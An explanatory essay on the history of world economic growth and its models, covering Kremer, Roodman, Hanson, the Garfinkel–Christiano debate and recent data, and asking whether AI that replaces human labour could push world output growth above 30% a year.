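# Long-run changes in economic growth and whether advanced AI could make growth explosive

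## Growth rates, growth models and what counts as explosive growth

Economic growth is the rise over time in the goods and services that people produce, usually expressed as a percentage per year. Two long records of growth give conflicting ideas of what the next hundred years might hold. In the countries with the most advanced technology and the highest incomes (the "frontier", usually represented by the United States), income per person has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century and shows no sign of speeding up. Growth in world output, however, has sped up over the long run, first passing 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

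Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, set these two trends against each other. Extend the frontier trend to 2100, and income per person in rich countries ends up a little over four times what it is now. Extend the pattern in world output, and growth climbs from 3% to 30% a year within decades, because the rise from 0.03% to 0.3% took about 6,400 years and the rise from 0.3% to 3% only about 500. (Three points taken this crudely would have put the next step around the middle of the twentieth century, so nobody should lean on them without a properly fitted model.)

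David Roodman built a statistical model of world output whose median forecast is that output becomes infinite in 2047. Tom Davidson asked whether AI that replaces human labour could bring about such an acceleration. Both did this work as researchers at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. It wanted to know how large the effects of AI on society might be and how soon they might come, because larger and earlier effects would strengthen the case for spending on the risks of advanced AI rather than on its other causes, such as farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness.

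### Output, income and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It also equals world population multiplied by average income, since what buyers spend on goods and services becomes someone's income. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimates that 4 million people each lived on about $400 a year in 1990 prices, which gives a GWP of $1.6 billion. His estimate for 2019 is about $74 trillion, twice his figure for 2000.

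GWP is population times average income, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of their growth rates. If population grows by 1% a year and average income by 2%, GWP grows by about 3%. Davidson splits GWP growth into three parts: growth of income at the frontier, catch-up by poorer countries that adopt technology already in use elsewhere, and growth of population. The frontier series leaves out catch-up and population, which is one reason it can stay flat while GWP growth changes.

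Growth in income per person in the United States, England and France also accelerates if the series starts in 1700 or earlier, but not if it starts in 1900. Growth since 1900 has been steadiest in the United States, where it has averaged 1.8% a year for 150 years, while Western Europe grew noticeably faster in the second half of the twentieth century than in the first.

Doubling times are easier to picture than growth rates. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The world economy would take about 2,300 years to double at 0.03% a year, 230 years at 0.3%, 23 years at 3%, and two years and eight months at 30%. Frontier income, which grows at 2% a year, doubles every 35 years.

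### Exponential and superexponential growth

Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays fixed, so that every doubling takes the same time, and superexponential when the percentage rate rises. Exponential growth can be very slow, as in an economy that grows by 0.1% a year forever, although people often use "exponential" loosely for anything that grows fast.

The table compares two imaginary economies that both start with an output of 100 and a growth rate of 3%, compounded continuously. One keeps that rate. In the other, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. This link is steeper than the historical data suggest, but it makes the arithmetic simple.

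| Output | Exponential: growth rate | Exponential: year reached | Superexponential: growth rate | Superexponential: year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 0 | 3% | 0 |
| 200 | 3% | 23 | 6% | 16.7 |
| 400 | 3% | 46 | 12% | 25.0 |
| 800 | 3% | 69 | 24% | 29.2 |
| 1,600 | 3% | 92 | 48% | 31.3 |

Each doubling in the superexponential economy takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times (16.7 years, 8.3, 4.2, 2.1 and so on) add up to a finite total of 33.3 years, at which point output in the equation becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

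On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, exponential growth is a straight line and superexponential growth curves upward. World output curves upward on such a graph. Two decades before Davidson's report, *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2000) found this curve in estimates of world output from year 0 to 2000.

The equation dY/dt = kY^p covers most of the cases that growth economists discuss. Here dY/dt is the amount by which output Y rises per unit of time, k is a constant and p sets the shape of the curve. If p is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, however slightly, the growth rate keeps rising and output reaches infinity at a finite date. In the table's superexponential economy, p is 2. Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge case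 because it requires p to be exactly 1, and a small change in either direction leads to a different long-run outcome.

Superexponential growth does not always end in a singularity, where output reaches infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this depends on the formula for growth. Suppose that output follows a general rule dY/dt = f(Y). Since 1/f(Y) is the time taken per unit of additional output, the time output needs to rise from its starting level Y₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(Y) from Y₀ upward. A singularity exists only if that integral is finite. For f(Y) = Y·log(Y), the growth rate is log(Y), which rises without limit as Y rises, but the integral is infinite. Output then follows a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially, and stays finite at every date. Evidence that growth has accelerated therefore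 does not by itself show that a singularity lies ahead.

Economists can use a model with a singularity without believing that output will become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects that. They expect some limit missing from the equation to take effect first, and use the equation for the period before then. Such a curve could be badly wrong about its last few years and still be right about a thousandfold rise before them, though the equation doesn't show where it stops being useful.

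### What output is made from

To say why growth speeds up or stays steady, economists need an account of where output comes from. The standard starting point is a production function:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Here K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much capital matters relative to labour. A is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. If A doubles while the number of workers and machines stays the same, output doubles. Economists cannot observe A directly, so they measure output, capital and labour, and attribute to A any output growth that the inputs do not explain. Measured growth in A therefore reflects better technology, better ways of organising work and measurement errors.

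If α is 0.3, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by 23% (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) illustrates this with laptops. A billion excellent new laptops, given to the workers who would gain most from them, would raise world output. A second billion would still help somewhat. After ten billion, another billion would make little difference, because nobody would be free to use them. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, and it is why saving and investing cannot keep income growing forever if nothing else changes.

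If the numbers of workers and machines both double, output exactly doubles, as one would expect if every factory were copied and staffed with a second, identical workforce. This is called constant returns to scale. Output per person stays the same because output and the workforce have grown in proportion.

Technology works differently, because a second factory needs its own machines and workers but can use the same blueprint as the first. Economists call this property non-rivalry, meaning that one firm's use of a design takes nothing away from another firm that uses it. The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on non-rivalry in a 1990 paper that both Roodman and Davidson draw on. An idea has to be found only once, however large the economy that uses it. If an economy doubles its capital, its labour and its level of technology, A, output rises fourfold (2 × 2^α × 2^(1−α) = 4). This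 is a case of increasing returns to scale, in which doubling all the inputs more than doubles output. Theories of accelerating growth start from this property.

The production function also shows how fast technology must improve to sustain steady growth in income. If capital grows in step with output, as it roughly must over long periods, income per person grows at the growth rate of A divided by (1 − α). With α at 0.3, the frontier's 2% a year requires TFP growth of about 1.4%. Many forecasts of world output to 2100 assume that technology will keep improving at roughly that rate. Economists call the models behind them exogenous growth models, because the source of growth lies outside the equations. Davidson reviewed a number of these models and concluded that they add little to the raw trend, because they produce steady growth only as a result of the modeller's assumption of steady technical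 progress. An endogenous growth model has to explain where that progress comes from.

### Where ideas come from

Endogenous models do this with an idea production function, an equation for how fast technology improves given the research effort that goes into it and the technology already reached. A common version, which goes back to work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995, is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·R^λ

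R is research input, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ, normally between 0 and 1, allows for duplication. Twice as many researchers working at the same time make less than twice the progress, because some of them pursue the same discovery or get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. When β is positive, each further 1% improvement takes more research than the last.

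Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, R^λ / A^β. If the number of researchers is fixed, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate falls towards zero because the denominator rises with A. To keep that rate constant, R^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so technology can grow steadily only at λ/β times the growth rate of research.

That ratio, r = λ/β, is the returns to research, the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. (When research grows at a steady rate, cumulative and yearly research double in the same time, so either can be used.) If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, r is 0.5 and the growth rate of technology is the square root of R, divided by A. Once technology has doubled, the economy needs four times as many researchers to keep the same growth rate, so research must double twice for each doubling of technology. With the same λ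 but β = 0.25, r would be 2, and each doubling of research would double technology twice.

With r at 0.5, TFP growth of 1.4% a year would require research effort to grow by 2.8% a year indefinitely. Theories with this feature, called semi-endogenous growth theories, explain steady growth in income by steady growth in the number of researchers and imply that growth will fade if that number stops rising.

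The value r = 1 matters in the special case where better technology itself supplies more researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research and A measures how efficiently they run, so that a fixed stock of chips C supports C·A artificial researchers. Replacing R with C·A turns the equation into dA/dt = C^λ·A^(1+λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the exponent on A is also above 1 and growth accelerates even with no additional chips. If r is below 1, growth slows down. Ord's paper instead uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point as λ/β but can otherwise differ from it. For example, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.25.

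### Outside and inside views

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways of making a forecast. An inside view is built from the details of the case. Someone planning to renovate a kitchen, for example, can list the jobs, estimate how many days each will take and add them up. An outside view is based on the record of similar past events, such as how long other people's kitchen renovations took. Planners who rely on the inside view tend to be too optimistic because their lists leave out unforeseen delays.

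The advice to take the outside view only partly settles how to forecast growth, because extending the 2% trend and extending ten thousand years of acceleration are both outside views. They disagree because they treat different stretches of history as similar to the coming century, and there is only one world economy to learn from. Davidson puts more weight on the frontier trend for near-term forecasts, since its data are newer and better, and shifts weight to the long series as the horizon lengthens. From the two trends alone, he would neither rule out explosive growth by 2100 nor confidently expect it. The raw record doesn't seem to support a firmer conclusion without an inside view as well, which requires a theory of why growth accelerated and a judgement about whether AI would change the conditions that later made it steady.

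### Why 30% a year

Davidson defines explosive growth as GWP growth of more than 30% a year. This is ten times the recent rate of about 3%, and it continues the pattern of tenfold increases in the historical record. The threshold also stems from a draft report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra on when powerful AI might arrive. She used "transformative AI" to mean AI that drives GWP growth to roughly 20–30% a year, and put the probability of such AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Davidson set out to see whether economics gave strong grounds for expecting growth of about 3% until the end of the century, in which case her estimates would have to be wrong.

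Davidson illustrates the rate by imagining past changes happening ten times as fast. Britain and the United States electrified their factories and homes between 1880 and 1950, which would have taken seven years at that speed. The spread of mobile phones, from the first commercial model in 1983 to some 3.5 billion smartphone users in 2021, would have taken about four. "Ten times" is approximate, because a decade of 30% growth multiplies output about 14-fold, while a century of 3% growth multiplies it about 19-fold. Davidson adds that growth this fast would not necessarily be good for people or the planet.

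Explosive growth and superexponential growth are different concepts. An economy that grew by a constant 35% a year would have explosive but only exponential growth. The rise in annual growth from 0.03% to 0.3% between 5000 BCE and 1400 was superexponential, though growth was far too slow to be explosive. Nothing in growth theory changes at exactly 30%, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. China averaged 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, one of the fastest long expansions of any large economy, mostly by catching up with existing technology from elsewhere. If AI raised world growth to 10%, output would double about every seven years, faster than it ever has, but growth would still be only a third of Davidson's threshold.

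## The historical record of world output and the first curves fitted to it

Economists have reconstructed the long rise in world output from estimates of population and living standards, because nobody measured even a single country's output for nearly all of the last 12,000 years. How useful this record is for predicting future growth depends partly on how good those estimates are, and researchers have fitted very different curves to them.

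### Building the series

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated world output by multiplying world population by average income. For population before the twentieth century, he relied on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Kremer (1993), who used the same atlas in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, reports that the atlas's figures after 200 BCE come mainly from historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, and its earlier figures from archaeology and anthropology. McEvedy and Jones wrote of the early figures that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky", or at least "not often", in a passage quoted in Open Philanthropy's plain-language account of the series.

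For income, Roodman used the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of the world average, which cover the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and increasingly frequent dates after that. For 10,000 BCE he used $400 a year, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. For the years in between, he assumed that income rose in step with population on a logarithmic scale. For example, population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in 1 CE. By 1000 BCE it had reached 50 million, about two-thirds of the way up on that scale, so his estimate of income for that year is also two-thirds of the way from $400 to Maddison's $467 for 1 CE. That gives about $440 a head and a GWP of about $22 billion.

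This rule can get the direction of change wrong. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and historians think the survivors became better off because land was less crowded. But in Roodman's series, average world income falls over that century, from $551 to $541, because population fell. The economist Brad De Long had earlier estimated ancient incomes from ancient population growth, using the relationship between population growth and income in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. His estimates showed a clear rise in income between 1 and 1000 CE, where Maddison later found a slight fall. De Long also multiplied growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman left this out because goods had improved before 1800 too, by an amount he couldn't estimate.

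The choice of method has a fairly small effect on estimates of early growth because income per person changes little. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, income per person rises by about a sixth in Roodman's series, while population rises more than fortyfold, so almost all early GWP growth comes from population growth. Even doubling the assumed $400 would lower average GWP growth over this period only from 0.039% to 0.032% a year.

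The table gives selected values from the series, with the average growth rate since the previous date.

| Year | GWP (1990 dollars) | Average growth since previous date | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | $1.6 billion | | |
| 1 CE | $78 billion | 0.04% a year | 1,800 years |
| 1700 | $397 billion | 0.10% | 720 years |
| 1820 | $741 billion | 0.52% | 133 years |
| 1950 | $5.3 trillion | 1.5% | 46 years |
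| 2019 | $73.6 trillion | 3.9% | 18 years |

Growth speeds up at every step in the table, but the early steps are so long that they hide reversals. In the population figures that Kremer took from the atlas, growth reached 0.14% a year between 1000 and 500 BCE and did not exceed that rate until the eleventh century. Population stayed flat between 200 and 400 CE and shrank in the fourteenth century. It was flat again in the first half of the seventeenth century, when the Thirty Years' War devastated central Europe and the Ming dynasty fell in China.

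### How large the errors could be

Published estimates of past world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right, because authors have tended to copy and adjust one another's figures. HYDE, a database for climate modellers, gives much wider ranges: ±100% in 10,000 BCE, ±75% in 1 CE, ±25% in 1700, ±5% in 1900 and ±1% in 2000. Its compilers do not state how likely the true figure is to fall within these ranges. Roodman used the ranges to give ancient observations about a third of the weight of modern ones.

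Errors of this size could account for nearly all of the estimated acceleration after 1 CE, but not the acceleration after 1700. If the true figure for 1 CE were 75% higher than the estimate and the true figure for 1700 were 25% lower, average growth would be 0.044% a year before 1 CE and 0.046% a year from 1 CE to 1700. With errors in the opposite direction, the acceleration between these periods would be much larger than in the table. But no error within these ranges could reduce growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries from more than 1% a year to 0.1%.

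Assuming large errors in opposite directions is a severe test. If McEvedy and Jones overestimated population in 1 CE for reasons that also applied in 1700, much of the error would cancel when calculating the growth rate between those dates. Even so, the series is much better for comparing farming with industrial times than for comparing the early and late parts of the farming era.

### The doomsday equation

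The first people to fit an accelerating curve of this kind to such data and follow it to its end were Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, in the journal *Science* in 1960. They worked with population over the previous two thousand years. In Roodman's account, they began with a property of exponential growth that is easy to miss. If two separate populations each grow by 1% a year, the two together also grow by 1% a year, so exponential growth requires no interaction between people. Real people do interact. They compete for land, which slows growth, and they copy one another's inventions, which speeds it up. Both kinds of interaction depend on how many people there are, so the growth rate should depend on population too. In Roodman's notation, their equation was:

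dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

This is the equation dY/dt = kY^p from the previous section, with population y replacing output Y, s replacing k, and 1 + B replacing p. Dividing both sides by y gives a growth rate of s·y^B, so B is the scale effect, the percentage by which the growth rate rises when population rises by 1%.

The equation becomes easy to solve if one follows the quantity y^(−B) instead of y. This quantity gets smaller as population gets larger, and by the chain rule it falls at the constant rate sB. It therefore follows a straight line downward and reaches zero at some date t_c. Since y^(−B) can only be zero if y is infinite, population becomes infinite on that date. Written out, the solution is:

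y = (sB·(t_c − t))^(−1/B)

Von Foerster and his colleagues found a B of about 1 for population. When B is 1, y = 1/(s·(t_c − t)), and population doubles each time the time left until t_c halves. They gave t_c as Friday, 13 November 2026, presumably as a joke.

The table shows how well their curve worked, using a simplified version that sets B to exactly 1, keeps their date and chooses s so that the curve passes through the 1960 population. It compares this version with the series Kremer compiled and, in the last row, with today's world population.

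| Year | Curve | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 170 million |
| 1000 | 197 million | 265 million |
| 1500 | 383 million | 425 million |
| 1800 | 890 million | 900 million |
| 1900 | 1.59 billion | 1.63 billion |
| 1960 | 3.02 billion | 3.02 billion |
| 1990 | 5.48 billion | 5.33 billion |
| October 2026 | about 2 trillion | a little over 8 billion |

In October 2026, a few weeks before the predicted date, the curve's figure for world population is more than two hundred times too high. Yet thirty years after publication the curve was still within 3% of the actual population. This was partly luck, because population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, faster than the 1.6% on the curve, and this offset some of the slower growth that followed. World population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved, while the growth rate on the curve kept rising, to an average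 of 2.4% in the 1980s. A forecaster who checked only the number of people would not have noticed a problem until the 1990s, more than twenty years after growth had started to slow.

The cause was a fall in births as people grew richer, which demographers call the demographic transition. Famine and overcrowding had little to do with it. Before the transition, extra output had mostly gone into feeding more people, but afterwards it went increasingly into higher incomes. Population therefore stopped being a good measure of the size of the human economy, which is one reason later work used GWP instead. The failure of the 1960 curve doesn't refute an accelerating curve for GWP, but it shows that a good fit over two thousand years can break down within a decade when people's behaviour changes, and that the break can go unnoticed for some time.

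### Population as the source of invention

Von Foerster's team proposed their equation without an economic model of why growth should depend on population size. The economist Michael Kremer built one from two older ideas. The first, from Thomas Malthus, was that population rises when income is above subsistence and falls when it is below. The second was that each person has a fixed chance of inventing something, so a larger population produces more inventions, all of which everyone can use.

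Let output be Y = A·P^(1−θ)·T^θ, where A is technology, P is population, T is land and θ measures how much land matters. Kremer thought one-third a generous value for θ. With land fixed at 1, income per person is A/P^θ, which falls as population grows and rises as technology improves. If population always adjusts until income per person returns to subsistence, each 1% improvement in technology supports about 1/θ % more people, or 3% when θ is one-third. If technology also grows at the rate g·P, in proportion to the number of possible inventors, then population grows at the rate (g/θ)·P. This is von Foerster's equation with B equal to 1.

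Kremer also allowed for ideas becoming harder to find. If population is the research input in the previous section's idea production function, B becomes λ − θβ. When β is 1, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. If λ is also 1, B drops from 1 to two-thirds, but growth still accelerates because β lowers B only in proportion to θ.

To test the theory, Kremer regressed population growth on population, using 37 estimates that run from one million BCE to 1980. If technology had improved at a rate unrelated to population, he should have found no relationship. He found that each additional billion people went with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, and that the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero. When he estimated the exponent B from the data, he got 1.03, with a standard error of 0.08. Leaving out the last two observations, when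 births were already falling, raised it to 1.22. Without a correction for the uneven spacing of the dates, the estimates were 1.43 with all the observations and 0.91 without the last two, and Kremer advised treating all of these estimates with caution. Roodman later fitted a different statistical model and found a B for population of about half Kremer's 1.03, which still leads to a singularity, as any value above zero does.

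Kremer pointed out that random errors in the population data should hide a relationship like this rather than create it. If a historian's figure for some century is too low, growth from that century to the next will look too fast, making low population appear to go with high growth, the opposite of what the theory predicts. A shared bias would be a bigger problem, for instance if McEvedy and Jones had believed in steady acceleration and filled gaps in the data accordingly. As far as Kremer could tell, they instead believed that population jumped after great inventions and then levelled off.

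Kremer also looked for evidence that did not depend on estimates of ancient populations. When the ice sheets melted, about 12,000 years ago, rising seas separated several inhabited regions. He reasoned that these regions began with similar technology and with populations roughly proportional to their land area, so the largest should have advanced fastest. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes his comparison for 1500, just after Columbus's voyage restored contact. The Old World, with the most land, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with the cities, farming and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, followed by mainland Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers.

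Tasmania was fourth. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* describes its 10,000-year isolation as the longest known in human history. Its people lacked even technologies that mainland Australians had, including the boomerang, the spear-thrower, bone needles and stone tools with handles. Flinders Island, with about 680 square kilometres of land, was last. In a passage quoted in Collins's *More people, more ideas*, Kremer wrote that radiocarbon dates indicate its last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off, which suggests they may have lost technology they once had.

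The probability of five regions falling into this order by chance is 1 in 120, so the comparison deserves some weight. But the regions differed in more than size. The Old World had different plants and animals to domesticate, and Eurasia's long east–west axis may have helped crops and techniques spread. The tiny populations of Tasmania and Flinders Island may have struggled to preserve old skills, which is a different process from inventing new ones. The comparison makes it more believable that population size affects technology, but it cannot show that growth follows a smooth curve, and it gives no estimate of B.

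### Growth as a sequence of modes

The economist Robin Hanson fitted a different curve to much the same record in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). In his model, growth is steady for very long periods and then shifts to a much faster steady rate. Small sectors of an economy often grow fast for a while, but nearly always slow down when they are limited by the size of the whole economy. In Hanson's account, a few have instead transformed the economy around them and raised its growth rate to their own. He suggested that such a sector might be able to exist only once the economy reached a certain size or density.

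His data were De Long's, with newer estimates for the time before 10,000 BCE. He first added several exponential curves together. For a long time the slowest makes up most of the total, until a faster one that began tiny overtakes it. This needed four curves, one of which, with a doubling time of 58 years, seemed to be there only to smooth the path to industry. He then combined the curves with a formula that allowed each changeover to be sudden or gradual, and three were enough. These are the results from a revision of May 2000:

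| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of world output in this mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | more than 9.2 |

The late date for industry looks odd. In this version, the shift from farming to industry is so gradual that the world was still in the middle of it in 2000. Output was then doubling about every 15 years, and the doubling time was still falling toward six years.

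Hanson's formula had an average error of 1.7% by his measure, compared with 10% for the best single accelerating curve, which reached infinity in 2004. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for separate growth modes, because his formula has eight adjustable parameters and the single curve has three, and extra parameters nearly always improve a fit.

Hanson projected the next mode by assuming that it would speed up growth about as much as earlier ones had. Farming grew some 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry some 150 times as fast as farming. His third case was the growth of animal brains before humans appeared. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, and hunting grew some 150 times as fast as that. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these factors gives doubling times of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In the abstract, Hanson wrote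 that the record "weakly suggests" a similar conclusion, that a mode with a doubling time measured "in days, not years" might appear within a century.

The projection is only weakly supported, since small changes in method alter it a great deal. In June 1998, Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* had put the next doubling time at between one month and four years. His four-curve version gave a range from 0.05 to four years, depending on whether the odd 58-year curve counted as a mode. The timing is no more certain. The three-mode version put the next transition in 1976 or 1996, both already past when he wrote, if industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming had.

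His oldest figures have problems too. His figure of half a million people around 750,000 BCE came from a paper, but Roodman later found that the land area and population density stated in that paper multiply to 9.65 million. His starting figure of ten thousand people, two million years ago, came from genetics, which can show how many people alive then have descendants today but not how many others there were.

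Recent growth has been slower than the three-mode formula implies. In the formula, growth at the moment when industry overtakes farming is the average of the two modes' own rates, or about 5.5% a year in 2020. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. The industrial mode in this version was therefore too fast, and so were all the projections of the next mode, which start from industry's doubling time. If industry's doubling time is 15 years, the same three factors give a next mode that doubles every three to five weeks. That is almost as strange, so the correction matters less than the assumption that a jump of 150-fold or more will happen again.

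### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

Whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps matters for forecasting. If the growth rate has always risen with the size of the economy, further acceleration is normal and the steady growth of recent decades is the exception. If growth was roughly constant within each era, steady growth is normal and forecasters need to judge whether another jump is coming.

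*Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) argues that the early data are too poor to show smooth acceleration. Nobody disputes that growth rose after about 1500 and rose enormously after 1800, but Kremer's theory also requires growth to have climbed with population throughout the farming era. When Garfinkel fitted an equation of Kremer's kind to population figures that stopped at 1700, he got a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1 and includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth. He put little weight on this result because the population figures are unreliable.

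Garfinkel found a change of phase at least as plausible as one smooth process. Pre-industrial economies ran on muscle, wood and wind, most of their people were poor and uneducated farmers, and organised research hardly existed. He doubted that all these differences could be secondary to the number of people alive. He cited the economic historian Robert Allen for an example of how they might be connected. In Allen's account, expanding trade made wages in early modern England unusually high, and England also had unusually cheap coal. Machines that saved labour by burning fuel were therefore profitable there when they wouldn't have been elsewhere, and their spread eventually made steady investment in invention worthwhile. Garfinkel added that even population growth between 1500 and 1800 owed much to a single event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas.

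Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied with a calculation. Output grew about fivefold between 1 CE and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the previous ten thousand years, but in the series it grew only about fiftyfold. The uncertainty about output in 10,000 BCE is far too small to explain the gap, so growth must have sped up at some point before the industrial revolution.

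The calculation is most vulnerable to error in the figure for 1 CE. If output only doubled between then and 1700, the calculation implies growth of a hundredfold or less in the earlier period, which is quite believable. At the limits of the HYDE ranges, with the figure for 1 CE 75% higher and the one for 1700 25% lower, output still grows slightly more than that, about 2.2-fold. Christiano acknowledged this sensitivity and provisionally accepted Garfinkel's basic point that the data cannot show whether growth was speeding up much in the approach to the industrial revolution. Some of the acceleration in Christiano's calculation must come from the beginning of farming, which both sides accept as a real change in how fast populations could grow.

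He conceded less about the causes of the industrial revolution. He said that seven separate differences between farming and industrial societies are not an argument for a jump unless something made them all change together. If they changed at different times, their effects would be spread out and growth would accelerate smoothly. Garfinkel answered that they did change within the same few centuries, whether or not anyone can explain why, and that historians like Allen draw causal links between several of them.

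Garfinkel also looked at radiocarbon evidence, which is independent of the atlas. Archaeologists use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough measure of a region's population. Several of these studies find that population surged at different times in different regions, and the researchers usually link the surges to the start of intensive farming. Christiano suspected that they called farming "intensive" from whatever date population began to rise, which would make the explanation circular. Garfinkel thought this was possible, and gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data were no help in deciding the question.

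Roodman liked the radiocarbon evidence best of anything in Garfinkel's document, but had two objections to the rest. The first was that Garfinkel had argued mostly against a B of 1, when any B above zero produces accelerating growth and a singularity. A range that reaches 0.5 leaves plenty of room for a B above zero. The second was that a claim that jumps fit better than a smooth curve needs an explicit account of how the errors arise, because any curve fits any data if the leftover errors can take any form. Kremer had provided such an account, though Roodman thought it inconsistent, but Hanson and Garfinkel had not. Roodman still found jumps quite plausible, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past.

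Garfinkel came to see the two stories as at least comparably plausible. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* leans slightly the other way, calling the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with continuous acceleration. On the data alone, Garfinkel's view seems more convincing. The numbers before 1500 are too uncertain to establish a steady climb, so an estimate of B from the whole series depends heavily on a single episode, the industrial revolution, no matter how many ancient observations the regression includes.

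Accepting jumps does not make fast growth unlikely, though. Hanson's next mode is more extreme than most points on the smooth curve, and Roodman noted that a series of ever-faster modes would also lead to a singularity. Christiano's forecast hardly depended on the dispute. He read the record as showing that growth sometimes accelerates, after a wait roughly in line with the economy's current doubling time, and he took from it only a "maybe, maybe not" about the coming decades. That was still a large change from assuming the future will resemble the recent past, and it led him to look for the answer in what is happening to technology now.

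## How far recent growth counts against the long-run forecast

Roodman's statistical model, with its median forecast of infinite output in 2047, is based on GWP estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019, so later data can test it. In his equation, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, with a scale effect B of 0.55, and random shocks push output above or below the resulting path. Without shocks, growth would have been about 6.5% in 2019 and risen to between 8% and 9% by 2026, increasing world output by nearly 70% over the seven years.

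### Growth from 2020 to 2026

Actual growth was much slower than forecast. According to the International Monetary Fund, world output shrank by about 3% in the pandemic year of 2020, rebounded by more than 6% in 2021, has since grown 3% to 4% a year, and is projected to grow about 3% in 2026. Total growth over the seven years is about 22%, or a little under 3% a year. Growth came close to the forecast only in 2021, when much of it was recovery from the year before.

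Whether the recent shortfall refutes the model depends on how far the model allows output to stray from the path. Davidson gives the model's 80% range for the first year of explosive growth as 2034 to 2065. Because the equation ties the size of the shocks to the growth rate, this range implies that they are roughly 15% to 20% of world output in a typical year. With shocks that big, about three in ten of the model's simulated futures would show growth this slow or slower by 2026, so the shortfall is not unusual.

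The model passes this test only because its shocks are unrealistically large. World output fell 3% in 2020, its worst year since the Second World War, and a swing of 15% would be several times larger. A fairer test compares the model with the conventional 2019 forecast of about 3% growth a year. If that forecast had a standard error of one percentage point over seven years, the actual outcome was about ten times as probable under it as under Roodman's model. This is substantial evidence about near-term growth but weaker evidence about 2060, because a theory in which growth stays at 3% until some later change would have predicted recent growth just as well.

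The pattern of the model's errors counts against it more than the size of the latest error does. Roodman compared each observation since 1600 with a forecast from earlier data only. As Davidson points out, the figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 all fell above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, and those for 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 all fell below the 30th. In the model, shocks are independent from one period to the next. If that were true, four results in a row below the 30th percentile would have a less than 1% chance, and 2026 looks like a fifth. This overstates the case a little, since nobody chose the starting date of the run in advance. Whatever slowed growth in the late twentieth century has persisted, and the model cannot represent that persistence.

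### Forecasting from the level of output

Davidson's main statistical criticism is that the model predicts growth from the level of GWP and ignores how fast GWP has recently been growing. Its median growth forecast for 2020 was 7.1%, about twice the average rate of the previous two decades. Part of that jump occurs because the equation always raises the growth rate as the economy grows. The rest occurs because the model treats several decades of slow growth as bad luck that would end at once.

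The predicted date of the singularity depends heavily on the starting growth rate. On the path without shocks, the time left is 1/(B·g), where g is the current growth rate. At 6.5%, 28 years are left, which gives Roodman's median of 2047. An economy growing at 3% in 2026 has about 60 years left. If it followed the same law, its growth would pass 30% around 2080 and its output would become infinite in the late 2080s. Growth would take about half of those 60 years to rise from 3% to 6%, a step that Roodman's model treats as already complete.

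His method would restart the curve from the 2026 level of output, which gives a singularity in about 2051. Seven years of slow growth have therefore delayed the predicted date by only four years. If growth stays at 3%, the date will keep slipping by about seven months each year.

Davidson also objects that the theory behind the equation, like Kremer's, treats population as an accumulable input, one that increases when output increases. The demographic transition ended that link in developed countries from about 1880. He therefore reads the slow growth of recent decades as a sign that the model's predictions hold only when extra output leads to extra people.

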